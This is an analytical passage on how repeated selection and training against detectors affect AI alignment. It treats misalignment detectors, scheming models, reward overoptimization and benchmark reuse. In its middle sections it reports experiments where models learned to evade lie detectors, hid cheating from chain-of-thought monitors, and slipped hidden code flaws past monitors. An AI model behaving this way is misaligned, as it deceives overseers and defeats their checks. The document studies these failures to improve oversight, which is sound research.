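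Finally, the reward models in those experiments scored a given answer the same every time, and the winning answer was the one the user would get. By contrast, part of a recipe's measured gain may be luck, or may not carry over to a larger model, even without overoptimization.

Developers therefore have to measure directly where overoptimization begins for recipes.

### MacDermott's argument

In a 2025 post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott argued that these two uses of a measure differ in kind. A *misalignment detector* is a test for whether a model has aims its developers did not intend. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) discusses the post together with later experiments.

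In his example, 10% of the training ideas on a list produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones. The test is also easy to get around, because every misaligned model that fails is very close in weight space to a misaligned one that passes.

Suppose the developer adds a penalty to the training objective for failing the test. MacDermott expects gradient descent to avoid the penalty in the most direct way, by turning misaligned models that would have failed into misaligned models that pass. The chance of getting an aligned model would then stay at 10%. He does not claim to prove this step, since it depends on the path that training takes.

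Now suppose the developer leaves the test out of training, discards any model that fails and tries another idea at random until one passes. Out of 100 ideas, 10 produce aligned models, of which 9 pass, and 90 produce misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. So

$$P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9 + 0.9\times0.1} = 50\%.$$

Retraining until a model passes takes five or six runs on average, because 18% of models pass. Given the assumptions, the test is certain to remain as accurate as it was at the start, because nothing moves a failing model towards the nearby one that passes.

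The example also uses a pass mark, and the search stops once one model passes. This rule does not favor a model that passes by a wide margin over one that barely passes, so longer searches do not select for more extreme scores, where proxies tend to fail. Developers who instead run 100 ideas and keep the highest scorer do select for extreme scores.

The share of models that are misaligned in a way the developer's test would miss rises from 9% before the test to half among those that pass. Selection has reduced misalignment overall, but the test cannot detect any that remains.

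### Does training against a test only hide the problem?

The most doubtful premise is that training leaves the base rate at 10%. The post *when should we train against a scheming monitor* instead divides misaligned models into weak schemers, which a monitor catches, and strong schemers, which it misses. If training only removes the weak schemers, aligned models and strong schemers stay in their original ratio. With MacDermott's numbers, training would then give about 53% aligned models, almost the same as resampling. The post still advises almost never training this way, because it also makes strong schemers more likely, but then considers whether training might also generalize to genuine alignment.

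The two models differ only in what happens to the 81 misaligned models in 100 that fail the test. Let $g$ be the fraction of them that training makes genuinely aligned, and suppose that the rest learn to pass while staying misaligned. Then

$$P(\text{aligned after training}) = 0.10 + 0.81g.$$

MacDermott's premise is that $g$ is zero. Training matches resampling when $g$ is about 0.49, and beats it above that.

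Experiments have found both outcomes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that the research group FAR trained models on examples in which human raters preferred lies they had not detected, and labeled the training data with a lie detector that read the model's internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. Models lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, when training strongly penalized moving away from an honest starting model, or when FAR used a different training method.

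OpenAI got the outcome MacDermott feared when it trained a model on coding tasks while penalizing signs of cheating in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The model learned to cheat without revealing it in that reasoning. But Josh Levy pointed out that the monitor could not see the model's actions, so hiding the intention was enough to escape the penalty. In an Anthropic experiment, a model being trained to insert hidden flaws into code learned to get past either a monitor of its code alone or a monitor of its reasoning alone. Against both monitors together, its reasoning no longer helped it succeed.

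So a fixed base rate of 10% is too pessimistic for a strong detector and about right for a weak one. These experiments mostly concern lies and cheating that researchers could check. If a model were misaligned in a way that nobody could check, researchers could not measure $g$.

### Correlated ideas, low base rates and search with a memory

MacDermott's example also assumes that each idea has an independent chance of working. In practice, alignment may be easy enough that many ideas work or hard enough that hardly any do. In the extreme case, either all the ideas work or none do, with a 10% chance that they all work. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass whether or not the ideas work,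 so averaged over all cases the final model has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as the first model had before testing.

A developer who tries 20 ideas and reports only the one that passed leaves out the 19 failures, which are strong evidence that none of the ideas work. The argument therefore applies best when some ideas work, others do not, and the developer cannot tell in advance which will.

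Low base rates are a simpler problem. If 1% of ideas are sound and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. MacDermott accepts this objection. Several tests can help if their errors are independent, because each one multiplies the odds of alignment. Two tests as good as the one in his main example would raise 1% to 45%, and three would raise it to 88%. With tests that only double the odds, it would take seven to exceed 50%. Tests that miss the same problems add much less.

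The most important objection for automated research is that developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next. MacDermott acknowledges this, and also that developers usually want the highest score rather than just a pass. He still thinks this is closer to resampling than to gradient descent, because overfitting to validation data is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

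This is reasonable for a person who tries a few dozen ideas, and less so for an agent that adjusts its proposals after each of several hundred results. Suppose the agent gradually learns what passes, so that the fraction of its misaligned models that pass rises from 10% to $q$. If everything else stays the same,

$$P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.09}{0.09+0.9q}.$$

At $q$ = 30%, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 25%. At 90%, misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones and the chance returns to 10%, even though the test was never part of a training objective. Learning could also help, if the agent learns from the failures which recipes produce aligned models. The pass rate rises in both cases, so the developer cannot use it to tell them apart. The developer needs to recheck the test's accuracy on models that the agent produces later in the search.

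The cost of training also tempts developers to base each attempt on earlier failures. Resampling a large model means discarding an expensive run and starting over from a different idea. Making a small change to the failed recipe and testing again is much cheaper, but small changes are the most likely to produce a similar model that is still misaligned yet passes.

### From training signal to alarm

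A commenter on Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) took a position between treating selection and gradient training as the same thing and treating them as different in kind. Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued that developers might become able to detect misalignment reliably but have no good way to fix it except training against the detector, which would risk making it less accurate. The commenter, who had questioned him about *cognitive oversight* (monitoring a model's internal computation or reasoning), agreed that developers should train on such oversight to some extent, but said that some ways of doing so put less pressure on models to hide their thinking. When another reader proposed rolling a model back whenever oversight found a problem, the commenter answered that this was also a form of training on the oversight, and placed the options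 on a spectrum.

The commenter ranked four uses of a detector from most to least optimization pressure. In the first, the rate at which the detector fires is a term in the training loss. In the second, hill-climbing, developers leave that rate out of the loss but keep changes that lower it. In the third, a detection prompts researchers to work out what went wrong inside the model and change the training to fix the cause. In the fourth, a detection leads to a moratorium and, years later, a new approach to building AI. The commenter argued that even the fourth exerts some pressure, because people repeat it until the detector stops firing.

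Accept-or-reject selection belongs in the hill-climbing part of the spectrum, but it covers a wide range. A developer who tries unrelated ideas and keeps those that pass a threshold is close to the alarm end, while an agent that reads a precise score after every run and edits the recipe in response is much closer to the training end. The amount of information each run returns roughly indicates where a process falls. Each score in the overnight autoresearch session could carry up to 8 bits, while an alarm that goes off in one run out of 100 carries about 0.08 bits per run.

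The same commenter suggested having many detection techniques, training on almost none of them, hill-climbing on some, and keeping the best ones only as alarms. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes a similar view but is more willing to train on some measures if developers hold others back for evaluation. It stresses that the measures must fail in different ways. For example, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggests that developers who train against a fixed *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can probably fit a new one afterwards to check the result. He is more worried about refitting the probe every hundred steps during training, since this could teach the model to represent its thoughts in ways that no probe can easily read.

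Developers sometimes train against a measure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed models' chains of thought to the oversight signal during training, although Anthropic had meant to prevent this. One error went unnoticed for a long time and affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected fewer episodes, near the end of Opus 4.6's training. With Opus 4, the cause seems to have been that Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid such training. Developers should therefore check the training code and logs before relying on a measure they believe has been used only to detect problems.

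## How pressure and divergence add up over generations

Picking the best of ten candidates raises the score by about 1.5 standard deviations, and picking the best of a billion would raise it by only six. Many small rounds of selection can raise the score much more than one large round. How much more depends mainly on the candidates available in each new round.

### Selecting again from the winner's output

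Suppose a developer draws ten answers from a model, keeps the best, and trains the model until its first attempt is as good as its old best of ten. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, explain how such rounds combine. If a fraction $F$ of the original answers score below some level, the best of N scores below it with probability $F^N$. A second round raises this to the power N again. After G rounds the probability is

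$$F^{N^G},$$

which is the result of a single best-of-$N^G$ draw.

Fifty rounds of best-of-10 are therefore equivalent to picking the best of $10^{50}$ answers once, which nobody could do directly. If the original scores are normally distributed, this raises the model's average score by only about 15 of the original standard deviations. Each round makes the answers more alike, so the gain falls from 1.54 standard deviations in the first round to 0.97 in the second, 0.73 in the third and only about 0.15 in the fiftieth.

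Sessa and colleagues tested repeated selection on a summarization model. Repeated rounds of best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept raising the reward after training towards a single round of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 had levelled off. At equal KL divergence, repeated and one-off selection did about equally well. In a larger test on Gemma 7B, an open Google model, the reward rose steadily and KL grew linearly, which fits the formula's prediction that each later round adds about $\ln N$ nats. The rewards came from the same reward models that the training optimized against, so they show that the proxy rose but not whether the target did.

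Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Faster WIND* that the process eventually moves all the probability to the top-scoring answers among those the original model could produce, in their original proportions. It cannot create an answer that the original model would never give. Mixing the original model back in at every round keeps some of the original variety in the end. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a similar result for a softer rule, in which people choose among the candidates with some randomness. The expected reward rises and its variance vanishes. The results are less settled when people disagree about what is good. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) notes that models trained repeatedly on curated samples can drift or become unstable.

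### Selecting among fresh changes

Recipe selection usually has a better supply of variation. Each round tests new edits to the recipe that won the last one, so the candidates do not have to become more alike. If the effects of successive edits add up and their standard deviation $\sigma$ stays the same, the gains add up too:

$$\text{total gain} = G\,i_N\,\sigma.$$

For N = 10 and G = 50 this comes to $77\sigma$. Testing the same 500 edits in one batch and keeping the best would gain about $3\sigma$.

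A developer could gain more than $77\sigma$ from 500 experiments by testing edits one at a time and keeping every improvement. This would gain $0.40\sigma$ per test, or $199\sigma$ in total. Best-of-10 gains less because it discards nine edits per round, and about half of all edits are improvements if the average edit is neutral. The next table gives calculated gains, assuming that edit effects are normally distributed, measurements have no noise, and the developer can always keep the current recipe.

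| How the developer uses 500 experiments | Average edit is neutral | Average edit is $2\sigma$ worse |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of 500, keeping the best | $3.0\sigma$ | $1.0\sigma$ |
| 50 rounds of 10 | $77\sigma$ | $4.0\sigma$ |
| 500 single tests | $199\sigma$ | $4.2\sigma$ |

The last column is probably closer to real tuning, because most edits to a good recipe make it worse. Under the same assumptions, each accepted edit in Karpathy's two-day run was about $0.39\sigma$ better than the recipe it modified, so 20 of them would add up to about $8\sigma$. If all 700 edits had been tested in one batch, the best would have gained about $1.2\sigma$. Repeated selection would therefore have gained about six times as much as a single batch, compared with 25 times as much in the neutral case.

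Real effects also interact. If two edits each speed up training by removing the same bottleneck, accepting both would gain little more than accepting one.

### When useful variation runs out

Breeders have studied this problem for decades, since they also select repeatedly from a limited stock. Barton (2022), in *The "New Synthesis"*, describes a limit derived by the geneticist Alan Robertson. A population's *effective size* $N_e$ is the size of an idealized population that would lose variation at the same rate. For a trait that depends on very many genes, inbreeding removes a fraction $1/(2N_e)$ of the genetic variance in each generation, and the gain per generation shrinks in proportion. Adding up the shrinking gains gives

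$$\text{total response} = 2N_e \times \text{response in the first generation}.$$

According to Barton, the rule fits observations remarkably well, and large populations can keep responding for hundreds of generations.

*An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment* reports on mice bred for longer shin bones, with only 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation. The effective population size was 46, which puts the limit at about 90 generations, and the response was still steady at generation 17. Other mouse lines, bred for running on wheels or building nests, stopped responding after 20 to 25 generations. This may have been because natural selection started to oppose further change, rather than because the lines had lost variation.

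Long-term gains also depend on how many genes affect a trait. In the simulations of *Long-term response to genomic selection*, a trait that depended on a few genes of unequal importance rose by at most 321% over ten generations, compared with 372% to 384% for the other traits. Its variance fell quickly as selection used up the important genes. A training recipe in which a few settings have most of the effect should likewise improve quickly and then stall.

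Robertson's formula does not apply to recipes, because a strict accept-or-reject lineage keeps only one recipe per round. It carries no stock of variation forward and depends entirely on new proposals. The supply of good ideas can still run out. If the spread of the edits' effects shrinks by 2% per generation, the total gain from best-of-10 can never exceed $77\sigma$, and the first 50 generations bring $49\sigma$ of that. A falling acceptance rate and repeated proposals are signs that the supply is running out. In the large loop, a more capable model may produce ideas that its predecessor did not, which would widen the spread again.

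### Systematic shift and random drift

Over generations, selection pushes the target in a consistent direction if the score and the target are correlated. Each accepted edit also has side effects on the target that are unrelated to the score and are as likely to help as to harm.

Let $r$ be the correlation, across candidates, between the measured score and the effect on the target. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the effects on the target, and $\mu$ the average candidate's effect. Applying the breeders' formula in every round gives

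$$\text{expected change} = G(\mu + r\,i_N\,\tau), \qquad \text{random spread} \approx \sqrt{G}\,\tau.$$

The spread grows only with the square root of G because independent side effects partly cancel. So the random part dominates early and the systematic part dominates eventually. If $\mu$ is zero, they are equal when

$$G = \frac{1}{(r\,i_N)^2}.$$

| Size of the correlation | Generations until shift equals drift, N = 10 | N = 100 |
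|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 16 |
| 0.03 | 470 | 180 |
| 0.01 | 4,200 | 1,600 |

A correlation too weak to notice in any one generation can make a fall in the target almost certain over hundreds of generations. With $r = -0.1$ and N = 10, changes that raise the score slightly harm the target on average. The probability that the target has fallen is 56% after one generation. After 50 generations, the expected change is $-7.7\tau$ with a random spread of $7.1\tau$, and the probability of a fall is 86%. After 500 generations, it is above 99.9%.

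At the selection intensity of Karpathy's two-day run (2.29), the cumulative effect of selection through a correlation of 0.1 becomes as large as drift after 19 generations, about the length of that run.

Developers who estimated such a correlation from 100 candidates could easily mistake −0.1 for +0.1. After 50 generations of best-of-10, the two values lead to expected outcomes more than $15\tau$ apart. A developer who measured the target on all 500 candidates, including the rejected ones, could estimate the correlation with a standard error of about 0.045, so a true value of 0.1 would be 2.2 standard errors from zero. Comparing only the first and last recipes of the lineage would reduce this to 1.1 standard errors.

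### Positive, zero, negative and weakening correlation

In the benign case, the correlation between proxy and target stays positive and constant across generations. The target improves, but the proxy improves more, so the gap between them widens with each generation.

With zero correlation, selection puts no systematic pressure on the target, but the target still drifts, typically by about $7\tau$ in either direction after 50 generations. A company with a single lineage gets one draw from the distribution of possible drifts.

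Zero correlation is also when $\mu$ matters most. If edits tend to make the model slightly less honest, with $\mu = -0.1\tau$, the accumulated loss exceeds random drift after 100 generations. A correlation of 0.1 under best-of-10 would more than offset this loss, leaving an average gain of $0.05\tau$ per generation, but the accumulated gain would take about 340 generations to exceed the drift.

Properties that developers want at the same time can be negatively correlated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes reward models trained on people's comparisons of answers. Models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which answers people considered less harmful, and the reverse also held. Refusing a request is often the safest answer and the least helpful one. Larger reward models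 handled a mixture of both kinds of data better. These results concern judgments of answers, so they don't establish that recipe edits show the same negative correlation, but a lineage selected on helpfulness alone would be an obvious place to look for one.

The correlation between the proxy and the target is unlikely to stay constant over a long lineage. Edits that help both pass early, so a larger share of the remaining edits help only the proxy. Breeders see something similar. In *Long-term response to genomic selection*, past selection reduced both the accuracy of the estimates and the genetic variance, and gains declined over the generations.

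Suppose the correlation starts at 0.3 and falls by 0.01 per generation, again with best-of-10 and $\mu = 0$. The target's expected gain peaks at about $7\tau$ after 30 generations, when the correlation reaches zero, and returns to zero after about 60. If the correlation instead halves every ten generations, the expected gain levels off at about $7\tau$. The proxy rises at the same rate in both cases. The target's gains in the two cases are also hard to tell apart over the first 30 generations, because random drift reaches about $5.5\tau$ by then. To learn which case applied, a developer would need to measure the target repeatedly on candidates from late in the lineage.

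### The overoptimization curve on a fixed proxy

We can also model a weakening proxy with the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. For best-of-N, the target's gain was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the target peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats. One round of best-of-10 produces a divergence of 1.40 nats, or $d = 1.18$. How many rounds it takes to reach the peak depends on how the rounds combine.

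KL divergence adds across rounds when the choices in each round are independent. If the choice of dataset in one round doesn't affect the odds of choosing a particular learning rate in the next, the probability of both choices is the product of their probabilities. KL divergence is the average logarithm of a probability ratio, so the two divergences add. Under this rule, the target peaks after about four generations.

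Distance adds up when every round pushes in the same direction. Suppose each round lengthens the average answer by the same amount without changing the spread of lengths. Shifting a normal distribution by $x$ standard deviations produces a KL divergence of $x^2/2$, so ten equal shifts produce 100 times the KL of one and ten times the distance. In this case, the target peaks after about two generations. Gao and colleagues found approximately this pattern in reinforcement learning, where KL grew with the square of the number of steps.

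Repeated best-of-10 on a model's own output falls in between. Its total divergence is about $G\ln 10 - 1$ nats, so every round after the first adds about 2.3 nats instead of 1.4, and the peak comes after three generations. The table gives the target's calculated gain under each rule. The last column is for a proxy rebuilt after every generation.

| Generation | KL adds | Own output | Distance adds | Refreshed proxy |
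|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.03 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 3.62 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.14 | −1.09 | 4.52 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.29 | −16.2 | 9.04 |

The figure of −16.2 is an extrapolation far outside the data. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-N up to about 10 nats, which a lineage passes in its third generation if distance adds and in its eighth if KL adds. Their curve also describes answers, and nobody has measured one for recipes. The comparison between the two rules is more useful than the figure. A lineage whose accepted edits all exploit one flaw, for example by each making answers a little longer, should reach its peak much sooner than one whose edits exploit unrelated flaws.

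Limiting KL divergence can help. Kwa and colleagues found that controlling KL is enough to guarantee good outcomes if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Over generations, though, the effect of a limit depends on which model KL is measured from. A limit of 5 nats from the original model caps the whole lineage, but if the limit is 5 nats from the previous generation, ten generations could end up 50 nats from the original if KL adds, or 500 if the square root of KL adds.

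### Refreshing the proxy

Developers can also replace the proxy between generations. In the simplest case, each generation starts at the beginning of a new curve with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The target then gains 0.90 every generation and never peaks.

The developer has to rebuild the proxy often enough to keep the target improving. If distance adds across generations and the developer rebuilds the proxy only every second generation, the average gain falls to 0.62 per generation. If the developer rebuilds it only every fifth generation, the target declines.

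Gao and colleagues derived a formula for repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, in which developers periodically train a new reward model on fresh human feedback. Suppose the model covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds. Each round gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and adding up all $k$ rounds gives

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k).$$

Covering a distance $d$ in $k$ rounds gains $\beta d\ln k$ more than covering it against one fixed reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a single round of distance 7.4 gains nothing, because the target rises and then falls back to where it began. Over the same total distance, two rounds gain about 2.6, four gain 5.1, and each further doubling of the number of rounds adds another 2.6.

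The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that distances add across rounds. The benefit cannot keep growing with $k$, because the reinforcement-learning curve is wrong for very short distances. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down below some minimum distance, which they did not know. Refreshing does not reduce the losses they attribute to $\alpha$, such as those from ordinary noise in the proxy.

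The same derivation with the best-of-N curve gives $d(\alpha - \beta d/k)$, so refreshing divides the damage by $k$, and the gain never exceeds $\alpha d$.

There is some evidence that refreshing the reward model works. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* compared two runs with equal amounts of comparison data. One run's reward model learned only from early models' answers, while the other's learned from an even mixture that included answers from later, better-optimized models. People clearly preferred the model trained with the mixture. But the refreshed reward model's accuracy was 74% on comparisons between early models' answers and only 67% on those between the latest models' answers. Better answers are harder to tell apart, which casts doubt on the assumption that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant.

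New proxies may also repeat old mistakes. If the people who compare answers always prefer confident ones, every reward model trained on their choices will score confident answers higher. A benchmark whose new questions follow the old template has the same weakness. Suppose that a quarter of $\beta$ comes from flaws that every new proxy shares and the rest from flaws that disappear with each refresh. If distance adds across generations, the target peaks after about seven generations of best-of-10, rather than two, and then declines.

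### Reusing one test

So far the proxy has been wrong about the target in ways that more data would not fix. A reused benchmark has another problem, because its particular questions favour some recipes by luck, and repeated selection accumulates that luck. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on how much. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a fixed recipe's score across different random sets of questions. Let $I$ be the *mutual information*, in nats, between the luck in the scores and the final choice of recipe, which measures how strongly the choice depends on that luck. Then

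$$|\text{average overestimate}| \le s\sqrt{2I}.$$

They also proved that the information adds up when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Choosing one of N candidates reveals at most $\ln N$ nats, so after G generations the overestimate cannot exceed

$$s\sqrt{2G\ln N}.$$

For a benchmark of 10,000 independent questions, each either right or wrong, $s$ is at most 0.5 percentage points. For N = 10 and G = 50, the square root is 15.2, so overfitting can inflate the score by at most 7.6 points. With 1,000 questions, the limit is 24 points. Keeping the limit below one point would take about 576,000 questions.

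The limit grows with the square root of G, whereas real gains from fresh changes can grow with G itself. One test contains only a limited amount of luck. If 50 successive edits each contribute an independent share of it, and the total for any fixed recipe still has a standard deviation of $s$, each edit's share has a standard deviation of only $s/\sqrt{50}$. Always picking the luckiest of ten useless edits would then inflate the score by

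$$50 \times 1.54 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{50}} = 10.9\,s,$$

or 5.4 points. So the limit of 7.6 is not absurdly loose in the worst case, where no edit has any real effect. Real differences between edits reduce the overestimate, as they do in a single round.

The limit assumes that each round reveals only the winner's identity. An agent that reads all 500 scores, at up to 8 bits each, could receive about 2,770 nats, which raises the limit from 7.6 points to 37. Russo and Zou note that exact scores can lead to errors on the order of $s\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ queries, or roughly 11 points for 500. This could happen if an agent recorded which useless edits had scored well by luck and then combined them. Adding random noise to the reported scores reduces the worst case to the order of $s\,k^{1/4}$, or about 2.4 points. Both estimates leave out a constant factor.

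They also suggest giving an analyst an information budget that each query draws down. A developer who wanted a guarantee of less than 2 points of score inflation on the 10,000-question benchmark could use 8 nats, enough for three generations of best-of-10. In practice most developers could continue for much longer, since the guarantee covers the worst case. Using a fresh set of questions in every generation would keep the limit at about 1.1 points, however many generations followed.

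### Clark's arithmetic

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied a simpler calculation to alignment in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). To illustrate compounding error, he supposed that an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate and that each generation of AI builds the next. The accuracy falls to 95.12% after 50 generations and to 60.5% after 500 (the last figure should be 60.6%). He said that things can go wrong quickly unless a technique is "100% accurate" and has a theoretical basis for staying accurate with smarter systems.

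The multiplication is correct if 99.9% is the chance that a generation stays aligned given that its predecessor was, and if nobody repairs failures, but both conditions are doubtful.

Failures may be correlated across generations. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the technique never fails, and a 1% chance that it has a flaw that gives it a 10% chance of failing in each generation. The first generation is again 99.9% reliable, but the chance of no failure after 500 generations is still about 99%. Correlation makes a clean record more likely in this example, but a developer with the flawed technique will almost certainly have a failure within 50 generations.

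Repair makes an even larger difference. If developers have a 1% chance of restoring alignment in each generation after a failure, the chance that the current generation is aligned is 96% after 50 generations and 91% after 500. With a 10% chance of repair, it stays at about 99%. These rates are invented, and repair requires somebody to notice the failure. A contributor to the discussion *Scalable oversight at Resolution* argues that automated alignment research faces errors that similar models share, with no independent correction. If the model that checks the work misses the same errors as the model that did it, the chance of repair could be close to zero, and Clark's figures would be about right.

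They could also be too optimistic. If the failure rate starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten generations because the systems become harder to supervise, the chance of no failure after 50 generations is about 65%, compared with 95% if the rate stays constant.

Selection also affects the failure rate. If one proposed change in 10,000 would make the model misaligned, and misalignment doesn't affect a candidate's score, best-of-10 selection accepts such a change in 0.01% of generations. After 500 generations, 95% of lineages are still free of misalignment. If misaligned candidates always score highest, the rate rises to 0.1% per generation, the rate Clark assumes, and only 61% of lineages are still free of misalignment after 500 generations.

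Clark's percentage could instead describe how closely each model preserves its predecessor's values. The result would then depend on whether the errors are in the same direction. Errors of 0.1% per generation that are always in the same direction compound to a 39% loss after 500 generations. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and leave a typical error of about 2%.

The calculation also depends on what counts as a generation. Clark meant whole AI systems that build their successors, and 500 of those would take a very long time at the current pace of releases. The overnight autoresearch session accepted 23 edits in ten and a half hours, and at that pace would reach 500 in under ten days. A failure rate of 0.1% per accepted edit would therefore be far more alarming than the same rate per released model, though no one has measured either rate.

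## Experiments and records that follow many rounds of selection

Nobody has followed a frontier model lineage through many generations of accept-or-reject selection while also measuring the target. The closest evidence comes from tests that researchers reused for years, from dairy cattle breeding, and from small experiments that repeat a round of training several times.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

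A benchmark score can be too high because selection has favored recipes that happen to do well on those particular questions. This is *overfitting to the items*, and testing on new questions written in the same way would reveal it. A benchmark can also *measure the wrong thing*. For example, a benchmark that gives higher scores to long answers will still do so on any new set of questions.

Let $S$ be a recipe's score on the reused questions, $F$ its average score on unlimited fresh questions from the same source, and $T$ its value on the target in the same units. Then

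$$S - T = (S - F) + (F - T).$$

Russo and Zou's bound on reusing one test limits only $S - F$. No number of questions limits $F - T$.

### A decade of reused image tests

Image recognition has one of the longest records of test reuse. For years researchers tried new designs, published those that scored well on shared tests, and built on one another's successes. This amounted to accept-or-reject selection across a whole field, with most of the rejections unrecorded.

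Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new versions of two of these tests. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, which uses small pictures in ten classes, and 10,000 for ImageNet, which uses photographs in a thousand. They followed the original sourcing and labeling process as closely as they could, drawing the images from the same sources. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

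The pattern of these losses doesn't fit severe overfitting, although their size suggests it. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because they had been through the most selection. Instead, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The models' ranking hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply a little harder. When they asked paid workers to pick out examples of each class, the workers picked some correct images more often than others. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set when the new images matched the original pick rates, and 2.1 points higher when they were the most frequently picked images from the same pool. That 14-point difference is about as large as the range of accuracy among the convolutional networks they tested that came after AlexNet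 (2012).

The slopes of 1.7 and 1.1 are weaker evidence than they look, because a harder test spreads out the scores of models that were close to 100%. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of difficulty that allows a better check. It converts accuracy into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If the new test is harder but the spread of difficulty is the same, every model should lose the same amount on this scale. Their published accuracies convert to the following losses.

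| Test and model | Old images | New images | Loss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.36 |

On CIFAR-10, the best network shows no more overfitting than the old method. On ImageNet, the best network's extra loss is equivalent to about 1.5 points of accuracy, which is not much more than the sampling error. Recht and colleagues point out that this kind of comparison would miss overfitting that inflated every model's score equally.

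For a test of 10,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's original test, Russo and Zou's bound allows up to 7.6 points of inflation after only 50 generations of best-of-10, so the worst case poorly predicted the actual inflation. One likely reason is that ordinary training produces similar models that make similar mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance and selecting the best one adds less inflation.

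Another possible reason is that researchers learn little from failed attempts. Blum and Hardt based a competition scoring rule on this idea in *The Ladder* (2015). Under the rule, entrants see a new score only when a submission clearly beats their previous best. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest, the rule produced almost the same rankings as ordinary scoring. An automated loop could similarly tell its agent only whether an edit passed, not what it scored.

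### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner measurement of overfitting to the items. It splits each test set at random into two parts. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part determine the winner. Both parts come from the same source, so the difference between the two scores estimates $S - F$ directly.

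*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gaps were usually under one percentage point. The gaps were often larger than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, but too little to matter much.

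The exceptions mostly had very small test sets. One contest had 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 recordings from seven people. With 90 independent examples, chance in which examples are chosen can give a model's accuracy a standard deviation of up to 5.3 percentage points. In the contest with the most submissions, which had 249,344 public examples, that standard deviation was at most 0.1 points. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also plots several competitions with conspicuous gaps, although a gap can also arise when the two parts of a test contain different kinds of examples.

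Automated tuning may be riskier than the average contest suggests. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Higgs boson detection contest in which one team tuned its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team's public results developed a sharp peak that did not appear in its private results, and it fell from first place to eighth. Of all these entrants, that team worked most like an AI agent in a tuning loop.

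### Picking a variant for the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers to a question of their own. New questions arrive every day, so a developer cannot memorize the test. But Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4.

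If all 27 versions had been equally good, the best one's score would have been too high by about two standard errors on average, and new votes would remove that excess. If the versions really differed, Meta would also have selected for whatever Arena's voters like, and new votes would not undo that. Arena also did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use, so users might never receive the selected model.

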